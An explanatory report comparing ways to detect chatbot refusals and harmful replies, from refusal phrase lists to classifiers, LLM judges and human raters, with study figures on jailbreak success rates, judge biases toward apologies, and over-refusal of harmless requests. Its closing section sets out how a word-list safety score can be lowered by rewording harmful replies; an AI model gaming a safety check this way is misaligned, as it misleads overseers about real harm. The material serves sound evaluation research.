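### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a user asks for a fake review accusing a restaurant of food poisoning. Here are four invented replies.

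| Reply | Phrase list | Human reader |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Refusal | Refusal |
| "I'm sorry you had a bad evening. Here's a review: 'I spent three days in hospital after the mussels...'" | Refusal | Compliance |
| "The soup was so bad that my spoon filed for divorce." | Compliance | Harmless joke |
| "I'd rather not invent an illness, but I could help you write an honest review." | Compliance | Refusal |

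The second reply makes the chatbot look safer than it is, and the last two make it look more dangerous.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2025) classifies replies by content instead of wording. A reply fulfills a request if it provides substantial content that directly helps with it, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. Any other reply is a refusal, including one that begins "Sure, here is my response" and then provides nothing useful.

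### How well phrase lists match human labels on SORRY-Bench

SORRY-Bench, by Xie and colleagues, has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from fraud to unqualified medical advice. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 replies from various models, and 30.4% of the replies fulfilled the request. The team used 2,640 of the labels to train judges and the other 4,400 to test those judges and other methods.

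| Method | Kappa with human labels | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.84 | 112 s |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.81 | 11 s |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.79 | 260 s |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 13 s |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 | 13 s |
| Refusal phrase list | 0.37 | about 0 s |
| Perspective | 0.01 | 45 s |

The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they learned from labels that the same people made under the same definition. GPT-4o had no such training and still did more than twice as well as the list. The list is the fastest method, but a small fine-tuned model takes only 11 seconds, so speed is little reason to prefer the list.

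The test was difficult for a phrase list because half of the labelled replies were to rewritten requests, including misspelled and translated ones. An English list can't detect a refusal written in Tamil. Some models just repeated the translated request, and others produced nonsense. People labelled such replies as refusals because they contain no help, but a phrase list would usually count them as compliance, which probably explains part of the list's low kappa.

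Llama Guard 2 and Perspective scored low for a different reason, which is that neither was built to detect refusals. Instructions for committing fraud can be polite, and so can a refusal to give them, so Perspective's toxicity ratings are almost unrelated to which of the two a reply contains. Wan and colleagues found the same with another toxicity classifier, which flagged 3 of 1,040 replies, none among the 48 that their annotator had judged harmful.

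Llama Guard 2, a moderation model from Meta, detects unsafe content, which is closer to what SORRY-Bench measures but still not the same. In some of the 44 categories, such as legal advice and promoting a religion, a chatbot can fully comply with a request in a reply that most moderators would allow. These two kappas are therefore not evidence that the tools perform their intended tasks poorly. They do show that the term "safety classifier" is too vague for anyone who needs a tool to determine whether a chatbot refused.

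### Eight methods on the same replies

Wan and colleagues compared eight methods on the same replies. They ran a known attack on two of Meta's older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with the same 520 harmful requests. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies and judged 48 of them harmful. For severe requests, such as ones about weapons or hacking, a reply was harmful if the model agreed and offered steps, even ones that might not work. For milder requests, such as ones for fake news, the reply had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count.

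The phrase list missed 7 of the 48 harmful replies and wrongly counted 27 others as harmful. That makes 68 supposed successes, of which 41 were real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{41}{68} \approx 60\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{41}{48} \approx 85\%$$

The LLM judges in this comparison all use GPT-4o, with four different prompts from published papers. Precision and recall are calculated from the error counts.

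| Method | Missed | Wrongly added | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, yes or no, criteria stated | 9 | 8 | 83% | 81% | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 94% | 0.79 |
| LLM judge, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 76% | 79% | 0.76 |
| LLM judge, scale, criteria stated | 7 | 24 | 63% | 85% | 0.71 |
| Refusal phrase list | 7 | 27 | 60% | 85% | 0.69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 56% | 0.65 |
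| LLM judge, scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 67% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% | 27% | 0.21 |

The list matched the human labels better than one of the LLM judges and the HarmBench classifier, which was built to judge whether attacks succeed. One person assigned all the labels, so small differences in kappa don't mean much. All eight methods agreed that 918 replies were harmless and 10 were harmful, leaving 112 on which they could differ.

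One model, asked for fake news, wrote a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. The phrase list counts this reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. Another model agreed to a bomb-making request but gave a recipe for sauce instead.

The list also got the comparison between the two models roughly right. The human labels gave attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the list gave 6.7% and 6.3%. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which would suggest that Llama 3 is much easier to attack. Most of that gap arose because the tool flagged refusals as harmful when the requests were about bombs and other weapons.

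### A list can exaggerate a weak attack and understate a strong one

The list put the overall success rate of this attack at 6.5%, when the human labels put it at 4.6%. The direction of that error depends on how often the models comply. If the list's recall (85%) and false-positive rate (27 of 992, or 2.7%) held elsewhere, then by the earlier formula for the share of replies flagged, at a prevalence of *p* it would report

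$$0.85p + 0.027(1-p)$$

The measured rate of harmful replies equals the true rate, *p*, when *p* is about 16%. Below that, the measured rate is too high because most replies are harmless, and counting even a small share of them as harmful adds many errors. Above it, the measured rate is too low because the list misses more harmful replies than the number of harmless ones it counts as harmful.

A second attack by Wan and colleagues made both models comply with most requests. Measured with the phrase list, its success rate was 76.5% for Llama 2 and 83.1% for Llama 3, while six of the other seven methods gave figures between 86.5% and 97.1%. Nobody labelled these replies by hand, but the formula predicts a gap of about this size, since a true rate of 95% would be measured as 81%. The likely cause is that the list includes entries like "never" and "is not", which often appear in long, helpful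 answers.

### Why the same method scores 0.37 in one study and 0.80 in another

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for phrase lists. The study used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as how to kill a Python process. Three of the researchers labelled each reply as a refusal or not. Searching the replies for listed phrases reached a kappa of 0.80 with their labels, and the WildGuard classifier reached 0.93. The annotators' kappas with one another ranged from 0.79 to 0.91, so the list did about as well as the pair of annotators who agreed least.

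These figures for the two tools cover only the 401 replies on which the annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. On the full set, string matching agreed with individual annotators 84% to 88% of the time, and WildGuard 88% to 95%. Many of the disputed replies were neither clear refusals nor clear answers. One model, asked how to "annihilate" bed bugs, replied that it couldn't give specific pest control advice because it was an AI, then offered general information. Another, asked where to take a friend for dinner, replied with a question about what food the friend liked.

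Two other validations had results in between, and their lists made opposite errors. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models. The list's kappa was 0.54, compared with 0.80 for a judge trained on SORRY-Bench on the same replies. The list was right about 93% of the replies it marked as refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of refusals to people who defend computer systems, used a list that agreed with human labels on 80% of 200 replies (a kappa of 0.60) and found more refusals than people did. This list also includes ethics disclaimers and warnings about misuse, which a chatbot can add to a complete answer. That probably explains the extra refusals.

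The result depends on the model as well as on the list. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends string matching on XSTest because earlier researchers had checked it against three human annotators and anyone can reproduce it exactly. But it also reports that the method failed on a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. String matching found refusals in 0.4% of that model's replies, while Llama Guard 3 found them in 3.2%. A base model hasn't learned the standard refusal phrases, so it declines in other words. A list works best on a model that has learned those phrases, and testing it on such a model overstates how well it will work on others.

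The position of a phrase also affects how reliably it indicates a refusal. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias across nationalities, reports a hand check of 67 replies that a refusal filter had flagged. The phrase opened 54 of them, and all 54 were refusals. It came later in the other 13, four of which were substantive answers. A rule that checked only openings would have avoided those four errors but missed nine real refusals. Two of the errors were the only flagged replies from Gemma 3 and Mistral, one each, so a comparison of models based on the raw flags would have wrongly counted one refusal for each. The filter's results also varied slightly with the style of apostrophe in words like "can't".

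### Newer chatbots have stopped apologizing

The word "sorry" was once an excellent sign of a refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies, after checking its classifications against human labels. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models they compared over time, those from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in 0% to 4%.

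Newer models still refuse openly, but their wording is less predictable. Across all 16 models, 90% of refusals explicitly stated that the model would not do what the user asked. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "I'm not going to help with this", which is clearly a refusal but matches none of the 37 phrases in the list that Wan and colleagues tested.

A list that matches old chatbots' refusals better than new ones' can make progress look like decline. Suppose an old chatbot and a new one both refuse 90% of harmful requests, and none of their other replies contain a listed phrase. If the list matches 95% of the old chatbot's refusals, its measured compliance rate will be 14.5%. If the list matches only 60% of the new chatbot's refusals, its measured rate will be 46%.

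Li and colleagues also found that 2% of requests produced no reply, only an error showing that a separate safety filter had blocked the request. A program that searches an empty reply for refusal phrases finds none and records compliance, so an evaluator has to count blocked requests separately.

### Replies that refuse and help at once

Phrase lists classify each reply as either a refusal or compliance. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, an announcement from August 2025, describes a training method for GPT-5 that deliberately abandons this division. In one example, a user asks for the exact electrical specifications needed to ignite fireworks from a distance, a request that could come from a professional or from someone building a bomb. An earlier model, o3, treated the request as innocent and gave the numbers. GPT-5 began with "Sorry", declined to give specifications, then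 pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

A phrase list would give this reply the same label as a one-line refusal. If GPT-5 had given the same advice without the opening sentence, the list might well have counted it as compliance, but neither label shows whether the advice was safe.

In the paper of the same title, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain how the training produces such replies. For each reply, one model gives a safety score *s* and another a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

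$$r = h \cdot s$$

A dangerous answer with a safety score of *s* = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. Suppose, with invented values, that two other replies are both fully safe (*s* = 1). A bare refusal might have a helpfulness score of *h* = 0.1 and get a reward of 0.1, while a reply that withholds the dangerous part and helps with the rest might have *h* = 0.6 and get 0.6. This kind of training pushes a chatbot away from the plain refusals that phrase lists detect best.

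Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and graded safety and helpfulness separately. On malicious requests, the two were about equally safe, but the second model's safe replies were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale. On requests that could be innocent or harmful, the second model was safer. If its replies contained fewer stock refusals, a phrase list would have rated the safer model as worse.

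This style isn't limited to OpenAI. Of the replies that Li and colleagues classified as non-compliant, 39% gave the user some other substantive help. Researchers don't agree on how to label replies that stop partway. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives written rules for cases that keyword matching tends to get wrong. It counts an answer that stays on a harmful topic but leaves out the usable details as a refusal, and a reply that only asks for clarification as ambiguous. Li and colleagues' scheme could count the first kind of answer as partial compliance if it delivered a recognizable part of what the user wanted. The refusal rate can therefore change with the labeling rules even when people read every reply.

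LLM judges have trouble with these replies as well. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two judge models label replies from 21 open-weight chatbots. The judges' estimates of how often each chatbot refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.99. For how often each gave harmful help, the correlation was only 0.36, and the disagreements were mostly about partial disclaimers, indirect help and answers that opened with a safety warning. (Apologies can also sway a judge, whatever follows them.)

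### Refusing more is not the same as being safer

Even a correct count of refusals is informative only if the evaluator knows what the chatbot refused. Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 chatbots refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.03, or almost none.

| Chatbot | Refused harmless requests | Gave unsafe answers to harmful requests |
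|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata gave unsafe answers far more often than Qwen, which hardly ever refused a harmless request. But a count of refusals on ordinary traffic, where most requests are harmless, would probably rank Airavata as the safest of these four. Anyone counting refusal phrases in a deployed chatbot's answers therefore also needs to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and that step can go wrong too.

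Some operators, though, want their chatbot to decline certain topics altogether. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters* (not the benchmark review of the same name), describe safety testing at Singapore's government technology agency. They give the example of a customer service chatbot for refunds, which its operator may want to stay out of any conversation about self-harm, even if its answer would be safe and kind. A safety classifier would pass that answer, but a check for refusals would show that the chatbot had failed to decline. Such a chatbot might also decline in a few fixed sentences, and a short list written for those sentences could detect its refusals well.

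The agency tested two public chatbots before release, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones. The chatbots' replies differed so much that the agency found an LLM judge more effective than a phrase list for detecting refusals in both.

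## How reliable are the classifiers and human ratings that would replace a word list?

An evaluator who finds a phrase list inadequate, as Singapore's agency did, can use a classifier, an LLM judge or human raters instead. These methods differ in how much of a conversation they cover and in what they assess, and both differences affect which errors they make.

### What each method reads

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a six-month-old can have honey on toast, and it replies, "Yes, a little is fine." The reply is harmful because honey can give babies botulism, a rare but dangerous illness.

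A toxicity classifier would almost certainly pass a harmful reply that is politely worded. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it is likely to drive people out of a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Perspective scores a short text from 0 to 1, without the message before it. It scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. A 400-word reply has roughly 2,400 characters, so about four fifths of it would have no effect on the score.

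The score is also easy to misread as the chance that a text is toxic. Jigsaw set the scale using a collection that was half toxic and half not. Suppose a score of 0.7 did mean a 70% chance of toxicity in that even mix. For a chatbot with toxic text in only 1% of its replies, the chance would be

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.01}{0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.99} \approx 2.3\%$$

Researchers usually turn the score into a yes or no with a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues found that many don't report which one they used.

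A safeguard model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, is a language model that its developers have trained for moderation. It can read the user's message, the reply and a written policy. Its verdict is a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the probabilities of the two words give a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{safe}) + P(\text{unsafe})}$$

A classifier could flag the reply about honey, but only if the policy covers bad health advice and the classifier has learned that honey is dangerous for babies.

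An LLM judge is usually a general-purpose model, and an evaluator can put almost anything into its instructions, including definitions, worked examples and earlier messages. The evaluator can ask for a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two replies. This flexibility is useful, but it means two studies that each used "an LLM judge" may have measured different things.

### Where LLM judges agree with people

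LLM judges can agree closely with people about whether a chatbot helped with a harmful request. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five chatbots. Each request came in five forms, including a Chinese translation and a mixture of Chinese and English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies, and a person labelled 185 of them without seeing Claude's verdicts. The table gives the kappas between Claude's verdicts and the person's labels.

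| | Gave unsafe help | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Mixed | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| All | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Agreement is high in every language. It is somewhat lower for the Chinese and mixed groups, but they had only 55 replies each, so the difference could be due to chance. A program that searched for fixed phrases labelled under 1% of all replies unsafe, while the judge labelled 8% to 13% unsafe on average, depending on the form of the request.

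Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge 250 of the replies. One judge called 21 unsafe and the other 19, but they disagreed on 12 replies (a kappa of 0.67) and both called only 14 unsafe. So two judges can agree on how common harm is and still disagree a good deal on which replies are harmful.

LLM judges can agree with people as closely as people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), the judges' severity scores for 80 final replies had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores, compared with 0.78 between humans.

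LLM judges seem to be more reliable on yes-or-no questions than on matters of degree. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) compared two LLM judges on 140 replies. They agreed closely on whether the chatbot complied (kappa 0.90), but gave the same harm score only 63% of the time. Almost all of the other scores were one point apart, so the disagreement matters little for an average score but more for a count of "severe" cases.

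### Less obvious harms

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six LLM judges on two kinds of request. One kind involved obvious harms such as violence and other crimes, and the other asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. They translated each exchange from English into five other languages and checked whether a judge's verdict stayed the same.

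The judges' consistency across languages on whether a reply was safe (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.37 to 0.80 for the obvious harms. For the second kind of request, it was 0.09 to 0.58 for the five judges for which it could be calculated. The sixth, GPT-4o mini, called every reply safe in every language, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but useless for telling safe replies from unsafe ones. The judge with an alpha of 0.09 was little better, giving the same verdict 98.7% of the time because it called nearly every reply safe. Some verdicts may have changed because of errors in the translations, which were made with Google Translate.

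Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the same English replies unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all. The judges' labels differed here mostly because they applied different definitions of "safe". Better models won't necessarily resolve that difference, but a written policy might.

Small judges can be much worse. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, to label about 280,000 replies to fifteen benchmarks. All three agreed on only about 22% of them. If each judge had picked at random between two options, all three would have agreed 25% of the time, though some labels may have had more than two options. A majority vote among such judges isn't much evidence.

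### False alarms and misses

Hu, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), ran general-purpose models and safeguard models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Llama flagged a sentence about how freeing it was to come out to one's parents, while OLMo did not flag "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur.

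On average, the four safeguard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but two of them missed many of the harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses come from the policy rather than from poor detection.

Which model is best depends on the job. If a share π of items is harmful and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, Hu gives the average cost as

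$$(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-positive rate} + \lambda\pi\cdot\text{miss rate}$$

If 1% of items are harmful and a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, OLMo's weighted error is 0.15 per item and Qwen's is 0.19. OLMo's is lower even though it misses over half of the harmful items, because false alarms far outnumber misses. But its flag rate would be useless as a measure of harm, since it would flag about 10% of all items when 1% are harmful.

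High agreement can also hide a large error in a comparison. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested AI agents with and without a memory of earlier tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the replies, and a person checked 855 pairs of them. They agreed on whether memory had made the reply unsafe in 91% of pairs. But Claude labeled 161 pairs as showing this effect and the person labeled 81, so Claude's ratings made the effect look about twice as large.

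LLM judges can also accept a harmful reply when it contains a warning. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two chatbots in ten languages by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the EU. The LLM judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of verdicts in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four other languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the chatbot gave a warning followed by harmful content, and the judge accepted the reply. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair wanted to run a DNA test on it. The chatbot explained what the test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and contained a warning, but the annotator thought it encouraged the test.

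### Can an apology sway an LLM judge?

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether features that have nothing to do with safety change a judge's verdict. They used 11 judges from five model families and 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse. They changed the replies in five ways:

- an apology at the start
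- a made-up source
- a closing offer of further help
- a longer wording with the same meaning
- a swap in the order of the two replies

One prompt asked for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. In the apology version, the reply says that as a chatbot it cannot respond, then gives the tweets.

In the first test, a judge compared each reply with an altered copy of it, and the right answer was always a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant subtracted how often the judge preferred the original from how often it preferred the altered copy, so an unbiased judge scores 0. When the altered copy had an added apology, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and GPT-4o scored 83. Command R scored −49, meaning it preferred the original more often.

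The second test was closer to ordinary use because the judges compared replies from two different chatbots. The researchers added the apology to all of one chatbot's replies, and that chatbot's win rate rose by up to 15 percentage points. The order of the replies had a larger effect, shifting Claude 3 Haiku's judgments by 29 points towards whichever reply came second. Longer wording and closing offers had little effect here, at most about 2 points.

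An evaluator can deal with the order effect by running each comparison in both orders. A bias toward apologies is harder to deal with, because newer chatbots apologize far less than older ones, and a judge with this bias could favour the older ones.

A judge that agreed more with human raters was not necessarily less biased toward apologies. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement with human raters, 71%, but scored 66 on the apology test. Command R Plus had the lowest, 62%, and scored −2. Both researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command R Plus. If most safe replies in a validation set begin with "sorry", a judge that merely favors apologies will look accurate.

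A panel of three judges with opposite biases did better than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected its judgments. All 11 judges are now old, and apologies may affect newer ones less. An evaluator can repeat the test on any new judge with few resources.

### Tools that change without notice

A classifier that a company hosts may score the same text differently next year, while a word list gives the same count unless someone edits it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, to rescore a public dataset of about 99,000 prompts. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 in the original scores, which dated from September 2020 or earlier, to 11,676 in February 2023. Jigsaw had retrained the model in the meantime.

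Such changes can reorder chatbots. HELM, a public benchmark, had ranked 37 models partly by their Perspective scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, with the benchmark only about six months old, 24 models changed places, and OpenAI's Curie rose from 35th to 23rd. The measured toxicity for a new method of reducing model toxicity also fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within a few months of publication. Anyone comparing the new score with older published ones would have credited the method with an improvement that came partly from Jigsaw's update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts each time to detect changes in the tool.

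Perspective's last day of service will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no direct help to users who need to move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, which preserves some old comparisons, but nobody will be able to score a new chatbot on the same scale. They warn that OpenAI's moderation service has the same weakness, because the company can replace the model without changing its name. Evaluators can avoid the problem by downloading a model and keeping that version.

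LLM judges can change their verdicts between runs even when the models haven't been updated. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran their judges twice at the setting that should make output most repeatable. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts and GPT-4o changed 3.1%, though most judges changed under 2%. The changes largely cancelled out, and chatbots' win rates moved by less than one point.

### Human raters

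How much human raters agree depends heavily on what they are rating. In *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), a doctoral student in psychology and a student of business informatics rated 50 chatbot replies to requests about topics such as suicide, drugs and violence.

| Criterion | Scale | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | yes or no | 0.85 |
| Points to outside help | yes or no | 0.89 |
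| Uses a psychological strategy | 1 to 5 | 0.20 |
| Fits the user's situation | 1 to 5 | 0.29 |

Part of the gap comes from the scales, since this kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement. But the first two criteria also concern things a reader can point to in the text, which a phrase list could partly detect. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLM judges, which were most consistent about regulated advice when asked whether a reply contained warnings or explanations. In both cases, agreement was highest on the features that word lists come closest to measuring.

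In the study by Barmina and colleagues, the LLM judge rated the use of psychological strategies an average of 0.94 points higher than the psychology student did and 0.56 points higher than the other human rater did. The researchers suggest that the people compared replies with psychological theory in general, while the judge scored them against what could reasonably be done with a short, vague request. If so, this is another case where ratings differed because the question was interpreted differently.

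When LLM judges and human raters get different instructions, their disagreements can look like errors by the judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant told their judges to choose a tie when two replies were equally safe. They encouraged their human raters to choose the better-written reply in that case, and to use a tie only if the replies were very similar. The raters had also been trained with a detailed rubric that the judges never received. Some of the disagreement between judges and raters is therefore probably not due to judge error.

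Expertise helps when the category is clear. Specialists in child sexual abuse material agreed on 97% of the pairs in that study. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI were also experts, but they agreed much less often because good clinicians can differ on how to answer someone in distress. Knowing one fact is enough to judge the reply about honey, but a rater who doesn't know it will pass the reply.

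Judging replies can also require local knowledge. The Cantonese annotators in the international exercise assessed replies under Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a chatbot would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada. Vij and colleagues also report that annotators sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again.

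Human rating is slow and can harm the raters. Three people who each spend one minute on each of 10,000 replies will work 500 hours in total. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, they will find about one. Pozzobon and colleagues point out that exposure to highly toxic text can cause lasting psychological harm.

Rating real conversations also raises a privacy problem. A rater needs context to judge a reply fairly, but the earlier messages may contain a diagnosis or the name of an abusive partner. Hartmann and colleagues note that any tool that considers the speaker and the conversation history has to hold more personal data, often about the people a leak would hurt most. Using an LLM judge reduces the number of people who read the messages, but someone still has to check the judge against human labels.

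### How OpenAI estimates rare conversations

OpenAI faced these problems when it published its October 2025 estimates for ChatGPT. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

OpenAI says these estimates are initial and may change materially, since small differences in method can have a large effect on estimates of such rare events. It estimated that one message in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that rate is correct, and a detector finds 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so the raw count would be about 11 times the true number. OpenAI makes the same point using tests for rare diseases. It doesn't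 report its system's precision or recall, or a margin of error for the estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off they might be.

Classifiers can also miss harmful content. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

OpenAI also used three methods to measure how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired replies. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's published pass rates.

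| Topic | Live traffic | Clinicians | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | −65% | −39% | −89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | −65% | −52% | −61% |
| Emotional reliance | −80% | −42% | −94% |

All three show an improvement, which is good evidence that it is real, but its size varies a lot. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier GPT-5, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. The automated tests for psychosis and emotional reliance probably exaggerate the gain. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built them around cases its existing models handled badly. An old model will do poorly on a test made from its own failures, so almost any different model will look better.

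OpenAI warned that later figures might not be comparable with these because its tools keep changing. In October 2026 it promised to publish Community Safety Reports, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). The first, on preventing violence, is due in early 2027.

### The four methods compared

| | Word list | Classifier | LLM judge | Human raters |
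|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Almost nothing | Low | Higher, but practical for many thousands of replies | High, and the work can be distressing |
| **Repeatability** | Exact, with the same list and matching rule | Usually exact for a saved version; a hosted one can change unannounced | A few percent of verdicts may change between runs | Raters differ from each other and sometimes from their earlier selves |
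| **Context** | Usually the words of the reply | Often the reply alone; safeguard models can also read the user's message and a policy | Whatever fits in the instructions | The conversation, plus the rater's own knowledge |
| **Transparency** | Anyone can trace a flag to a word | Hard to trace, even when the model is public | Evaluators can publish the instructions, but a judge's stated reason may not be the real one | Raters can explain and discuss their verdicts |
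| **Typical error** | Misses harm in ordinary words | Flags dialect and identity terms; misses harms outside its training or policy | Trusts apologies and warnings; applies its own idea of "safe" | Disagrees on matters of degree; misses what only an expert would notice |

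## How easily can a word-list score be improved without making the chatbot safer?

A measure can track harm well until a developer starts trying to improve the score. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 article about monetary policy. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), he observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. The better-known version, now called Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

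### The argument, premise by premise

For a word-list metric, the argument runs as follows:

1. The score depends only on which words appear in the replies.
2. A chatbot can express most harmful content in other words.
3. Pressure to improve the score therefore rewards rewording.
4. So the score stops tracking harm.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is false when the word itself causes the harm. For example, a chatbot that stops calling users slurs has improved, even if it is still rude to them. The second premise is also weaker for content that needs exact terms, since instructions for making a poison are less useful without the names of the ingredients.

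The third premise is true but incomplete, because pressure to lower the score also gives developers a reason to make replies safer. The invented chatbot gives 50 harmful replies in 1,000, and the list flags 20 of them along with 10 harmless replies, for a score of 3%. Its developer can lower that score to 2% in at least three ways.

| Change | Flagged replies | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 |
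| The chatbot gives about half as many harmful replies | 20 | 24 |
| It rewords ten of the flagged harmful replies | 20 | 50 |
| It avoids listed words in the ten flagged harmless replies | 20 | 50 |

Only the first change makes anyone safer, and it is probably the hardest.

The conclusion may also be too strong, because a score can lose some of its connection to harm without losing all of it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. They proved that the effect of optimizing the measure depends on how common very large errors are. Under a "weak" Goodhart's law, optimizing the measure further doesn't advance the goal, and under a "strong" one it harms the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which optimization remains useful because very large errors are rare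 enough compared with very large values of the goal.

The effect of improving a word-list score can depend on which words are listed. Training a chatbot to avoid slurs may be harmless, but training it to avoid the word "suicide" could do damage, because it then couldn't plainly ask a distressed user about suicide.

### Ways to move the score

If a developer blocks every listed word, the score is zero. When researchers did this in the BlenderBot experiment, the number of replies flagged by a classifier fell by less than half. Discarding any reply that contains a listed word and generating another should work better. If the replacements were harmful as often as replies without listed words, the invented chatbot's harm rate would fall from 5% to 3.1% (30 in 970). That is an improvement, but a score of zero would overstate it. The true gain would probably be smaller, since a request that led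 to one harmful reply may well lead to another. Users can also get around blocked words by misspelling them or using code words.

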